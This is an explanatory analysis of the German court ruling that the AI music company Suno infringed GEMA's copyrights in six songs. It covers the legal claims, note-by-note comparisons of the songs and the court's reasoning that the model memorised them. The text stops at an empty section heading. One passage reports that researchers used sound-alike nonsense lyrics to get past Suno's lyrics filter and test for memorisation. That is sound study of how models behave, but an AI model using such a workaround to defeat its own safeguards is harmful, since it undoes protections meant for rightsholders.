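# GEMA v Suno: the German ruling that an AI music company infringed copyright

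## What was the case about, and what did the court decide?

On 31 July 2026 a German court ruled that Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, had infringed the copyright in six well-known pieces of music (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, case 42 O 763/25). GEMA, the society that licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers, lyricists and music publishers, had brought the suit. The court found infringements in Germany, where the public can use Suno's service, and in the United States, where Suno trained its AI. It ordered Suno to stop infringing, disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, the amount of which has not been set.

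### GEMA, Suno and the six songs

GEMA is a collecting society, a body that licenses and enforces copyright for many authors and publishers. It has more than 100,000 members in Germany and represents over two million rights owners worldwide, according to its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*. Its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the suit was meant to get Suno to negotiate a licence and that GEMA does not want the company to disappear (*German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights*, 2026).

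Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Muscles from Munich*, a post on the legal blog Conflict of Laws about the hearing. Anyone with an internet connection can register for its music generator. Free accounts can produce ten songs a day for non-commercial use, while subscriptions at $10 and $30 a month allow 500 and 2,000 songs and permit commercial use. More than ten million people had used the program by May 2024. The suit concerned versions 3.5 and 4.

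The case went to the 42nd Civil Chamber of the Munich court, which specialises in copyright. Elke Schwager presided, King (2026) reported for the legal news site JUVE Patent. GEMA sued over six songs:

- "Atemlos durch die Nacht", by Kristina Bach, a hit for the singer Helene Fischer
- "Daddy Cool", by Frank Farian, which Boney M. recorded
- "Rasputin", by Frank Farian, Fred Jay and George Reyam, also for Boney M.
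- "Big in Japan", by Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens of the band Alphaville
- "Forever Young", by the same three
- the refrain of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of…)", which David Lubega, known as Lou Bega, and Christian Pletschacher added to an older piece by Pérez Prado

A song usually carries several rights with different owners. The composer has copyright in the musical work, meaning the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement; the lyricist has copyright in the words; and the record producer has a separate right in the recording. GEMA sued over the musical works alone. It gave the court the original recordings only so that the judges could hear the compositions. (Lyrics were the subject of GEMA's earlier suit against OpenAI, which it won before the same court in November 2025.)

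Between September 2024 and October 2025, nearly all the composers, or their heirs and representatives, signed agreements giving GEMA the exclusive right to use the works in AI systems. Frank Mertens, a co-author of the two Alphaville songs, did not. German law lets each co-author seek an injunction without the others, so GEMA could still ask the court to stop the use of those two songs, but it claimed damages only for the other four.

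Suno denied that any of the six songs was original enough for copyright. Under EU law, a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation, the result of free creative choices, and a composer may build such a work from familiar elements. The judges listened to the songs in the courtroom, read both sides' expert reports and found all six protected. "Rasputin" was perhaps the least obvious case, since part of its verse clearly resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim". Munich Regional Court I held that the composers had still made something new by joining that material to a refrain that the folk song lacks. For the other five, Suno's own expert had conceded at least a little originality in some passages.

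### How the music generator works

Suno trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the six songs. It needed complete recordings because a model cannot learn from excerpts how a piece of music unfolds over several minutes. The parties agreed on these facts, according to *First day of hearings in the legal dispute GEMA vs Suno Inc* (2026), an account of the hearing by the law firm HÄRTING.

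Suno took the songs from YouTube by stream ripping, which saves a stream as a file. To do this, it circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher. Every song on YouTube has a visible web address, where people can play it, and a hidden one, where the file is kept. The cipher generates the hidden address with a formula that changes often, so that ordinary users cannot easily download the file.

The company then attached information such as title, genre and lyrics to each recording, and converted both the recordings and the information into tokens, small units consisting only of numbers. For audio, this means cutting the sound into pieces 10 to 50 milliseconds long. Each token records features of one piece, such as its volume and timbre, and some detail is deliberately left out.

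Training uses these numbers to adjust another set of numbers, the model's parameters, also called weights. The parameters start at random. Over many cycles and billions of calculations, Suno's software adjusted them until the model could relate particular texts to particular sounds. The finished parameters determine what the model produces. Munich Regional Court I recorded as undisputed that they do not include the original audio files. The dispute was therefore about whether the songs could be "in" the model without those files.

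Suno's model combines two kinds of neural network, a transformer and a diffusion model. The transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The diffusion model estimates the noise in an audio signal, subtracts part of it and repeats the process until the signal is clean. Given the same inputs and internal state, these networks always calculate the same result. The same request can still produce different songs because the system then chooses partly at random among the likely tokens.

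A user writes a prompt, which can include lyrics or a description of a song, a musical style and a title. Within seconds the generator returns two recordings, called outputs. For the songs in dispute, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style, which for "Forever Young" was "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

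GEMA's case depends on two concepts, memorisation and regurgitation. Memorisation means that a model's parameters retain enough of a training item for the model to reproduce all or part of it. This has to be inferred or shown by technical means. Regurgitation means that training material appears in an output, where a listener can hear it.

### The rights at stake

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights, which means that only they may use a work in certain ways unless they agree otherwise or the law makes an exception. One of these is the right of reproduction, which covers copying all or part of a work. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act and the InfoSoc Directive, the EU's 2001 law on copyright in the information society, both protect this right.

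Communication to the public means letting the public experience a work at a distance. One form is making available, which lets people access the work at a place and time they choose, as on a streaming service. German law also gives authors a say over altered versions of their work if the creative elements that qualified the original for protection remain recognisable. A new work that keeps a sufficient distance from the original needs no consent.

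Suno relied on the text and data mining exception in EU and German law and on the American defence of fair use. The mining exception allows copying for automated analysis if the copier has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out by declaring a rights reservation, which must be machine-readable for online works. Fair use is more open-ended. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

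### The four infringements

Munich Regional Court I found that Suno had infringed the authors' rights in four ways:

1. Suno copied the songs in the United States in order to train its model. The court applied American copyright law and rejected the defence of fair use.
2. Suno stored the songs in Germany, in the parameters of the model. When people in Germany use the generator, they draw on copies of the model on servers in the country, and the court held that these copies contain reproductions of the songs under German law.
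3. Suno offered the model, and the application built on it, to users in Germany. The court treated the offer itself as a communication of the songs to the public under German law.
4. Suno's generator produced outputs containing altered versions of the songs. Under German law the court held Suno responsible for reproducing these versions and communicating them to the public.

German law governs the conduct in Germany under the EU's Rome II regulation, which applies the law of the country for which a claimant seeks protection. The American part of the ruling is more unusual. *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, describes this as the first major European judgment to hold that unlicensed AI training can infringe copyright even when it takes place outside the EU.

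GEMA lost one point. It had asked the court to classify both the offer of the model and the outputs as making the songs available or, failing that, as communication to the public, a broader right. The court rejected the first classification and accepted the second. This made little difference to GEMA, and Suno must still pay the costs of the proceedings. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), another law firm's summary, nevertheless lists making available as the right that the outputs infringed. Some English accounts instead use the term "public performance", but the German original, LG München I (2026), has *öffentliche Wiedergabe*, the usual term for communication to the public.

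### What GEMA and Suno argued

GEMA argued that the songs' music must be in the model's parameters, because lyrics, a title and a style were enough to reproduce it, and the odds of the model doing so by chance are negligible. It said the lyrics could not explain the similarity, because they determine little more than which syllables are stressed. It also said that its other attempts had produced infringing songs, though it chose for the court the output that showed each infringement most strikingly. GEMA argued that Suno was responsible for the outputs because it selected the training data and makes money from the service.

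GEMA also argued that the text and data mining exception could not apply, because a lasting copy inside a model serves no further analysis and someone who circumvents a technical barrier has no lawful access. Under American law, it argued that all four fair use factors favored it, stressing that Suno's songs compete with the originals in the same market.

Suno denied that its model stores any songs. It argued that the parameters hold learned patterns and general features of music, that they cannot be played as audio, and that converting music into tokens loses too much information for anyone to reconstruct a passage exactly. Suno added that the parameters have too little space for even 1 per cent of the training data, and asked why, if the model had stored only a few pieces, it would have stored these six.

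That last argument is weaker than it sounds. One per cent of a collection of millions of recordings is at least ten thousand recordings, so a model could be far too small to store the whole collection but still have ample room for six hits. It also would not be a strange coincidence if the stored songs were the ones in the lawsuit, because GEMA chose which songs to sue over.

Suno attributed the likeness to GEMA's prompts. GEMA had made 338 targeted attempts over several months, entering the complete lyrics each time, and Suno argued that the number and stress of the syllables necessarily shape a song's rhythm and the outline of its melody. Suno therefore argued that GEMA had caused the outputs and was responsible for them. It also said that using existing lyrics was contrary to the purpose of its generator, and that it now has filters to block them. GEMA replied that the filters did not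 exist when it sued and would not change what the model contains anyway.

Suno defended the training as fair use. It cited *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two American decisions that treated training AI on copyrighted works as highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose. Suno also argued that the Munich court lacked jurisdiction over the training because it took place entirely in the United States. The court based its jurisdiction on the German Collecting Societies Act, which allows a collecting society to bring several claims against the same infringer before a single court. Where German law applied, Suno argued that it had made no relevant use of the songs and that the text and data mining exception would cover any use it had made.

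### From the warning letter to the judgment

GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025, and GEMA filed its claim on 21 January. GEMA maintains that by then Suno had not answered repeated requests to take a licence. Suno complained that the letter was too superficial for it to trace the alleged infringements in its systems.

GEMA added its claim about copying for training on 21 October 2025, nine months into the suit. Until then, the case had been purely German. Suno objected, but the court allowed the claim because it would avoid a second trial on overlapping questions, such as how the model works and whether GEMA had the right to sue.

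Westphal and Preiss (2026), in *GEMA, Suno copyright hearing in Munich court postponed*, reported that the hearing would move from 26 January 2026 to 9 March. On that day the court played all the original songs and the disputed outputs. It also heard a witness on whether Frank Farian had composed the music of "Daddy Cool" alone. Suno disputed that he had, but the judges came to accept it. The court planned to give judgment on 12 June, then postponed it to 31 July. Wieduwilt (2026), in *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*, attributed the delay to internal administrative reasons.

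The Munich court is a court of first instance, and its judgment was not final when it was issued. Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it would consider an appeal. The deadline to appeal had not passed on 7 September, when The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) appeared in the newsletter of the London freelance branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists. The court made its orders provisionally enforceable, so GEMA can enforce them before any appeal is decided if it provides security, in the form of money or a guarantee, to cover Suno's losses should the ruling be overturned. King, however, described the judgment as not yet enforceable.

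## How close were Suno's recordings to the songs?

GEMA's evidence of copying was six recordings, one for each song, which Suno's generator had produced from only the lyrics, a title and a broad style. The court had to decide which parts of each song were original enough for copyright, and then whether a listener could still recognise those parts in the recording.

### The prompt test

Suno said GEMA had caused the resemblance by entering thousands of elaborate prompts. GEMA did enter 3,779 prompts, but Munich Regional Court I found that only 338 of them concerned the six songs. For each song, GEMA's team repeatedly entered the same prompt.

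| Song | Style entered | Prompts | Recordings, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |
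| Total | | 338 | 676 |

The court received only GEMA's clearest example for each song. GEMA may have had a close copy of "Atemlos" after a few attempts and carried on, so the figure of 176 doesn't establish how many attempts it needed or how often a prompt works.

At least one recording in 352 resembled "Atemlos", and at least one in eight resembled the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". The true rates could be much higher, but the evidence in the case doesn't show whether they were. GEMA said it had obtained other infringing versions of the six songs, but it did not submit them even after Suno disputed this. The further examples it did submit were of songs outside the lawsuit.

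Partly because of that omission, GEMA lost its claim that Suno had made the songs available. The court reasoned that a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts to get a song cannot get it at a time of their choosing. The judges used the figure again when they considered whether the outputs reached a public. Because the generator had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, they thought it would be enough if only one input in four, or one in 176, produced something close to the original. In both places they assumed a low success rate for the sake of argument, without measuring the actual rate.

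GEMA's selection also affects how to read the musical comparisons. They describe the best match from each batch, so they show what the generator can produce and say little about a typical result. One recording is enough for an infringement, however. (Whether the six recordings also prove that the model stores the songs is a separate question.)

### What makes a song original enough

A composer can make free choices in the melody, rhythm, tempo, harmony, arrangement or use of instruments. Copyright does not cover the simplest sequences of notes, well-known rhythms or the routine application of the rules of harmony. Because many pop songs share chords and forms, their originality often lies in how the composer combines such material.

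"Atemlos durch die Nacht" is a Schlager, a type of German-language pop song, in B major, although the English machine translation of the judgment gives the key as B flat. The song has a verse, a pre-chorus, a chorus, and a post-chorus that returns after every chorus. The court considered it unusual for the genre to have four sections with distinct melodies. The verse is also only six bars long, and the court cited the Beatles' "We Can Work It Out" as another song with this form.

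The melody of Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless Through the Night") becomes steadily more agitated. The verse opens with a third, a small interval, and the pre-chorus widens it into a three-note chord. The chorus starts on a high B and descends, and the post-chorus climbs higher, to C sharp. From the pre-chorus onwards, every phrase ends on a G sharp minor chord, where a listener would expect B major. The judges held that this build-up, which creates the "breathless" effect of the title, came from Bach's own creative choices. Suno pointed to other pieces with a similar move to a high note, including "My Polly" from 1899 and Noah Cyrus's "Punches" from 2018, but the judges found the move far less dramatic in those.

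The judges found that "Rasputin" borrows most clearly from the folk song "Kâtibim" in the second half of the verse and in one of the introduction's riffs. The first half of the verse is also similar, but its rhythm and phrase structure differ. The originality of "Rasputin" therefore lies largely in what the composers added to the borrowed tune. They added a balalaika and an instrumental opening of nearly a minute, which is unusually long for disco. Their most important addition was the chorus, which moves from B minor to a bluesy B major.

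The refrain of "Mambo No. 5" also contains a looped riff borrowed from the first seconds of a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado. Suno's expert described such bass lines as standard in Cuban piano music and the rhythm as generic mambo accompaniment. Because the riff was generic, the judges treated the refrain as a new work rather than an adaptation of Prado's piece, which helped GEMA.

Lubega and Pletschacher mainly added a two-bar sung phrase with two variations. The phrase keeps returning to the same notes while the chord underneath alternates between B flat seventh and E flat major. It sounds like someone reading out a list, and the court regarded this insistent repetition as the creative idea. The addition is small, and Suno's expert credited the new melody with only a low degree of originality.

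The same expert's concessions on the other songs varied. For "Atemlos", they covered several passages of the melody, including the second part of the chorus. For "Big in Japan", they covered the vocal melody and two instrumental parts. The clearest concessions for "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young" concerned instruments. The expert accepted the string parts of "Daddy Cool" as original but considered its vocals barely original. In "Forever Young", the expert singled out some small synthesizer figures in the introduction and a trumpet melody at the end.

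Suno argued that its generator had not reproduced the parts of "Forever Young" that the company conceded were original, since neither the introduction nor the closing trumpet solo has a counterpart in the output. The argument failed because the judges held that the vocal melody was original too. They saw no relevant borrowing from Pachelbel's Canon, and no relevant similarity to Cat Stevens's "Wild World" except that both verse melodies descend.

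### When an altered version still infringes

None of the six outputs is an exact copy. Suno argued that they differed enough from the originals to count as new works under section 23 of the German Copyright Act, because the elements that made the songs eligible for copyright protection were no longer recognisable in them.

The court took the details of its test from recent decisions of the EU Court of Justice. A recording can sound quite different overall and still infringe if an average music listener can hear a protected element of the song in it. Even a small part is enough if it expresses its author's own creation. GEMA also claimed that the outputs distorted the songs, which would violate a separate right of the author, but the judges did not decide this because they had already found an infringement.

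"Forever Young" is probably the easiest of the six to follow on paper. Its verse melody falls in thirds, first from G, then from F, then from E, taking two bars over each. At the end it stops on A instead of the expected G, so that it sounds unfinished. The court called this a "melodic question mark" (in translation) and counted it among the song's creative choices. Its comparison found the following:

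| Feature | Original | Suno's output |
|---|---|---|
| Verse melody | Falling thirds from G, F and E | The same, except for one ornamental note in bar 4 |
| End of the verse | Melody stops on A, with an A minor chord | Same melody, without the A minor chord |
| Chord in bar 6 | D minor | An indistinct D major |
| Opening of the chorus | Melody descends through G, E and C | The same |
| Bar 31, in the chorus | Melody falls to A | Melody stays on C |
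| Tempo | Slow, like a ballad | Beat doubled |
| Trumpet | Solo at the end | No closing solo, but a melody of about 20 seconds after the first chorus |

The court identified one different note in the verse and one in the chorus. The difference in the chorus is hard to hear because the two notes, A and C, both belong to the underlying F major chord. The faster beat and missing solo make Suno's version a different recording, but GEMA sued over the composition, and most of the tune is there. A shared style could not explain the similarity, since countless melodies would suit a synth-pop ballad.

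The output for "Atemlos" is also close to the original. It has the same key, tempo and four sections, and an almost identical chorus melody. It lacks the introduction and the short ending, and its pre-chorus resolves to B major, while the original's leaves the harmony open.

The match for "Daddy Cool" is looser. The judges said there was no doubt about the other five songs, and that the original elements of "Daddy Cool" were recognisable as well. The verse and chorus keep their question-and-answer structure, with only small changes to the melody. But the bass riff is simpler, some chords differ, and the strings, which Suno's expert had rated most highly, match only in their general character.

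"Rasputin" looks more doubtful than the court allowed. The song's originality depends heavily on its chorus. In Suno's version, the chorus turns to D major instead of B major, which the judges admitted was harmonically weaker. Its melody only partly overlaps with the original, and the judges described it as a second, lower voice through which a listener can still make out the tune. Much of the accompaniment is missing, including the balalaika and string riffs.

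The rhythm is identical, and the contrast between verse and chorus remains. But these similarities are weaker evidence than a matching melody, and similarities in the verse matter less where the folk song has the same notes. Other judges could reasonably reach a different conclusion about this song and still accept the result for "Forever Young".

GEMA described the outputs as "so similar as to be indistinguishable" from the originals, but the judges repeatedly called them simplified versions. Listeners would not mistake Suno's "Rasputin" for Boney M.'s, but the law does not require that degree of similarity for infringement.

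### Why the judges relied on their own ears

Suno asked the court to appoint a music expert, first on whether the songs were original and then on whether they were recognisable in the outputs. In a German civil case, such an expert reports to the court, not to either party. The judges refused both requests.

The judges assessed originality by how a piece strikes people who are reasonably familiar with music and receptive to it, a group in which they included themselves. They found the hearing and the parties' own expert reports sufficient to decide the question. For recognisability, they counted themselves among average listeners. They also compared scores, mostly from a report that GEMA had submitted, and noted that Suno's transcriptions differed in only a few places.

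GEMA made its arguments about recognisability in a brief dated 3 March 2026, six days before the hearing. Suno objected that the brief was too late. The court accepted it because Suno had until 7 April to answer.

The judges refused to appoint an expert on originality, citing *Goldrapper* (2015), a decision by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, on when pieces of music qualify for copyright. They took it to mean that a court needs its own expert only in exceptional cases, such as when the disputed passage is extremely short. That reading suited their refusal, but the heading of *Goldrapper* refers to a trial judge assessing a piece's originality by listening to it and obtaining an expert report, which makes the expert sound like a normal part of the assessment.

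An ordinary listener can hear that two tunes match, but is unlikely to know whether six-bar verses are rare in Schlager or whether a bass line is standard in Cuban music. Judgments about originality often depend on such facts, which is a practical reason for wanting an independent expert. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* describes the chamber as "conducting its own musicological analysis". The chamber did reach its own conclusions, but on facts of this kind it had to choose between the parties' hired experts.

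The objection is weak against the findings on recognisability, because the law makes the average listener the standard. On originality, the expert's concessions weaken the objection for five of the songs, though less so where they concerned only the instruments. The court mentioned no concession for "Rasputin", whose protection depends on how far the composers moved away from a folk tune. A neutral expert would have been most useful on that question.

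## Why did the court conclude that the songs are stored in the model?

Munich Regional Court I found that the model had memorised all six songs. It inferred that the parameters contain them, without searching the parameters, because Suno had trained the model on the songs and they were recognisable in the outputs even though GEMA's prompts contained no music. Chance was an implausible explanation for pieces of this length and complexity.

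### From recording to output

Each token covers 10 to 50 milliseconds of audio, so a three-minute song becomes between 3,600 and 18,000 tokens. Some detail is lost when the tokens are made, in a step called quantisation. Suno's software then turned the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers that also capture how closely tokens are related.

The judgment describes training only in outline, as the gradual adjustment of the parameters over many cycles. A transformer is usually trained to predict the next token in a real piece. The software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Over millions of recordings, these adjustments capture general patterns, such as which chords tend to follow one another. They can also make the continuation of a particular song more probable, especially if that song occurs many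 times in the data.

Suno trained the diffusion model on audio with artificial noise added. From many examples, this network acquired the ability to tell noise from music.

In the finished generator, chance can enter when the system selects among the likely tokens. The calculations of the two networks themselves involve none.

An output can therefore come only from the prompt, the random choices and the parameters. (Users can also upload sample recordings, but GEMA entered only text.) If the generator produces a long, distinctive melody that was not in the prompt and that chance cannot explain, the information must have come from the parameters. The judges did not put the argument quite this way, but their finding depends on it.

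### What counts as memorisation

Some computer scientists count only exact copies of training data as memorisation, while others accept partial ones. The Munich court asked whether the parameters hold at least part of the content of a training item, rather than only patterns and correlations. It did not require an exact copy. Such a requirement would make little sense for music, because quantisation removes detail from every recording, and the judges reasoned that people can barely hear the missing detail.

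The judgment describes two ways to detect memorisation. If the training data are known, researchers can compare them with the model's outputs, provided that the prompts are simple and open and the outputs are complex enough. Otherwise, they can measure how likely the model is to produce a particular output, since memorised material tends to have a high probability. The court used the first method because Suno did not dispute that the six songs were in its training data.

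The court had used the same method in the case against OpenAI. The first headnote to its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), states that comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt can establish memorisation. The method is easier to apply to lyrics than to tunes, however, because anyone can check whether two texts have the same words, whereas tunes can match to varying degrees.

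Under German civil procedure, judges weigh all the evidence and decide whether they are convinced that a fact is true, so no technical threshold bound the court. To show that memorisation happens, the court cited research that GEMA had submitted. The oldest study was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Carlini and colleagues got a language model to reproduce passages of its training text, including personal information. GEMA also cited it to argue that Suno should have known about memorisation since 2021. The study did not cover music, so it mainly served to establish that memorisation occurs.

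The judges relied on *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), an article by Cooper and Grimmelmann, for the claims that models can contain training data and that a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. (In the English translation, the sentence ruling out coincidence refers to the reproduction of song lyrics, perhaps a remnant of the OpenAI judgment.) The judges cited a 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues only to show that researchers apply different standards of memorisation. That study looked at copyrighted books in open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download.

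Nicholas Carlini has reservations about this use of the research. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he wrote that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both that models infringe copyright and that they do not. He wrote the papers about privacy and security, where a typical worry is that a hospital might release a model trained on patient data.

The warning applies mainly to legal conclusions. An experiment can show that a model reproduces a training item, but not whether the law should treat the model as a copy. Suno submitted Carlini's essay to the court, but the judges cited it for the point that an image can count as memorised even if the output does not match it pixel for pixel, which helped GEMA.

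### Could the lyrics have produced the tunes?

Suno's main explanation for the resemblance was that GEMA had entered the complete lyrics. The court accepted that lyrics influence music to some extent, since stressed syllables usually fall on stressed beats and the number of syllables affects how long the notes last. But lyrics do not determine the pitches, the intervals between them, the chords or the tempo. The same lyrics can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Suno's own version of "Forever Young", for example, doubles the original's beat.

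The judges cited no research for this part of their reasoning, but some recent experiments support it. *MPEcho* (2026) describes a system that generates cover versions. When the system received only the sounds of the lyrics, its singing scored 0.07 for pitch accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. When it also received the melody, it scored 0.58. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the general sound quality also fell sharply without the melody, which suggests that the system works badly without that input.

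In a larger experiment, reported in *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) entered the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs into ACE-Step 1.5, an open music generator. They used software that recognises cover versions to compare the results with all 2,000 originals. With lyrics alone, the right original was among the ten closest matches for 2.2 per cent of the songs, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. The match rate rose to 5.5 per cent when ACE-Step also derived a description, tempo and key from the lyrics.

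If lyrics largely determined melodies, these figures should be much higher. They also suggest that ACE-Step rarely reproduces a song closely, but some of the 2,000 songs may not have been in its training data, which its developers have not documented.

Lyrics can still influence a music generator in another way. Vohra and colleagues found that a simple classifier using ACE-Step's internal representation of the lyrics could pick the right artist out of 100 in 34 per cent of cases. A classifier using only word frequencies managed 8.5 per cent. The model had evidently learned to associate certain kinds of lyrics with certain artists during training.

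Suno described a similar process in a brief of 13 February 2026. It wrote that training data can contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the statistical links between the work's title, genre or lyrics and musical properties such as key and rhythm. If a user then enters those details, especially rare ones, the output is likely to have similar properties. A song's complete lyrics are among the rarest details a user could enter. The court cited Suno's description when it explained how memorisation arises. The description is one of the most damaging points against Suno because it explains how lyrics could lead the model to reproduce a melody that they do not determine musically, and that explanation depends on what the parameters retain from training.

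The court described GEMA's prompts as simple and open. They left the music open, but they consisted of the same kinds of information that Suno had attached to the recordings in training. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a study of another music generator, deliberately reused the exact training inputs because that setting is most likely to reveal memorisation. GEMA's prompts were close to that setting. This does not weaken the inference that the melodies came from the parameters, but it means that someone who asks for an 80s synth-pop ballad with new lyrics is much less likely to get "Forever Young".

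### What did the tests on Suno show?

GEMA also submitted *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), a study that had tested Suno's generator directly. Suno's filter blocked most original lyrics, so the study used nonsense lyrics that sounded like them. For comparison, it also used paraphrases that kept the meaning of the lyrics but changed their sounds, and random words. An AI system that analyses audio scored from 0 to 1 how closely the outputs resembled the original songs.

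| Lyrics entered into Suno | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases with different sounds | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Nonsense that sounds like the original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The scoring system distinguished matches from mismatches. It gave outputs 65 to 92 points out of 100 when they were paired with the right original and 12 to 30 when they were paired with the wrong one. Roh and colleagues also reported that human listeners' ratings agreed well with their automatic measures.

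The experiment was small, however, with only six outputs from random words and eight from paraphrases. The melody score of 0.90 also looks high compared with the results for the eleven individual songs, which averaged about 0.74 and ranged from 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" to 0.93 for PSY's "Gentleman".

The study has a more basic weakness as evidence against Suno's argument, because lyrics that sound like the original keep its syllables and stresses, which Suno says shape the melody. A high score for such lyrics could therefore reflect memorisation, the influence of the syllables, or both. The paraphrases are more informative because they broke the syllable pattern. Their rhythm score fell sharply, but their melody score was still 0.60. This suggests that the melody did not depend on the syllables, though eight outputs are too few to settle the matter.

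Roh and colleagues were able to enter the original lyrics of two Cantonese songs into Suno because its filter did not block them. The outputs had striking melody scores of 0.99 and 0.90, but Cantonese is a poor language for testing whether lyrics determine a tune. The meaning of a Cantonese word depends on its pitch, so songwriters usually fit the words to the melody. The lyrics therefore contain more information about the tune than German or English lyrics would.

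The Munich judges cited this study when they described Suno's model as particularly susceptible to memorisation. The results do not show that it is more susceptible than other models, because the only other song generator in the study was YuE, an open model, and the researchers did not test the two on the same songs with the same kind of lyrics. The study does show that Suno's generator could reproduce the music of well-known songs when given suitable lyrics. The court needed to establish only this, and GEMA's six outputs were more direct evidence of it.

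### Did repeated prompting cause the result?

Suno also argued that GEMA had provoked the resemblance by trying repeatedly. The court replied that each attempt was a separate run with the same prompt and parameters, so the probabilities were the same every time. It contrasted this with leading questions in a conversation, where each message changes the context for the next answer. Repeated attempts made a resemblance more likely to turn up, but they did not change what the model could produce.

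GEMA could choose the best result from up to 352 recordings of a song, which makes a lucky match up to 352 times more likely. But even if a melody had only 30 notes, with just two plausible choices for each, there would be more than a billion possible melodies, and 352 attempts would have about a one in three million chance of hitting a particular one.

Real melodies are less random than this, since some notes are much more likely than others, and an infringing version need not match every note. But the outputs resemble the originals over far more than 30 notes, and also in harmony and structure. Suno did not claim that the outputs were accidental.

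The court considered one output per song sufficient, and GEMA submitted no more than that. If the generator can produce a melody only when its parameters contain it, then one successful output shows that the melody was also there during the failed attempts. The success rate would help show how readily the generator reproduces a song, but a low rate would not prove that the song is absent.

### Does a similar output prove storage?

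Suno defined memorisation as a state in which parts of a model specialise in recognising particular training data, and regurgitation as the reproduction of an exact copy. It called outputs that merely resemble training data "memorisation effects" and said that they do not prove that the model has memorised anything. GEMA answered that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effects".

Copyright experts also disagree about whether a model stores works, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Some think that a model holds only scattered fragments of information, which it assembles in response to a prompt based on probability. On this view, the work does not exist in the model beforehand.

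Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides could accept that training changed the model's parameters so that certain prompts lead to a recognisable version of "Forever Young". Suno would call this a learned probability, and the court called it memorisation. Whether it is also a copy is a legal question.

Another factual question is whether general musical knowledge could have been enough to produce the songs. The court stressed that the networks are deterministic, but a deterministic system can give the same answer every time without storing it. A pocket calculator does this when it works out 17 times 23 by following a rule. The case against Suno is stronger because no musical rule leads from the words of "Forever Young" to its melody. A model could not use general principles to work out the free choices that make a song original.

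The evidence of memorisation is therefore stronger where an output reproduces a song's original elements than where it reproduces common ones. In "Forever Young", nearly the whole vocal melody matches. In "Rasputin", the melody of the chorus matches only in part, and a model could have learned some of the verse from other recordings of the folk song it draws on. The court did not consider this difference in its findings on memorisation, which cover all six songs together.

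GEMA had claimed that the model memorised the songs completely and without changes. The court did not require proof of this, and the outputs show only that the model retained enough to produce simplified versions. It may have retained more, since one output may not reveal everything in the parameters, but comparing the outputs with the songs cannot establish this.

### Was there enough room in the parameters?

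Suno said that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data, but a model with far less capacity than that could still hold six songs. If, hypothetically, the training data contained five million recordings, 1 per cent would be 50,000 songs, and a model with a hundredth of that capacity could hold 500.

The comparison also overstates how much space the songs would need. GEMA sued over the compositions, which take up far less room than recordings. A three-minute MP3 of modest quality is nearly three megabytes. The pitch and length of 500 notes fit in about 1,000 bytes, roughly a three-thousandth of that. A neural network does not store a melody as compactly as a score does, and chords and instruments would add to the total, but a melody is still much smaller than its recording.

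The six songs could therefore fit in the model, although this arithmetic does not prove that they are there. Suno's argument would be a good answer to a claim that the model stores its entire training set, but the court pointed out that GEMA never made that claim.

The court held that GEMA did not have to explain why the model would have stored these six songs in particular, although the judgment contains a likely explanation. Citing research on models that write computer code, the judges noted that memorisation probably happens because the same item occurs repeatedly in the training data. Hits like "Daddy Cool" are more likely than obscure songs to appear many times, in different uploads, live recordings and cover versions.

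Less is known about how common memorisation is in music generators. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure it, and names YuE as an exception among major releases. It also reports that audio diffusion models memorise more when their training sets are smaller. Suno used millions of recordings, which should reduce memorisation, but a large training set does not prevent a model from memorising a song that occurs in it hundreds of times.

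*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* found very little memorisation in a system that generates separate parts of a piece, called stems. Listeners compared each generated stem with its closest matches in the training data. They identified one reproduction when the system was given inputs from its training, and none when it was given new inputs. These figures exclude reproductions of music by rightsholders whom the system's records already named for that output, so they are not totals. They suggest that memorisation can be rare even under conditions that encourage it. However, a system that rarely memorises music could still closely copy a few famous songs, and GEMA chose famous songs for its case.

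### Why did the judges refuse a technical expert?

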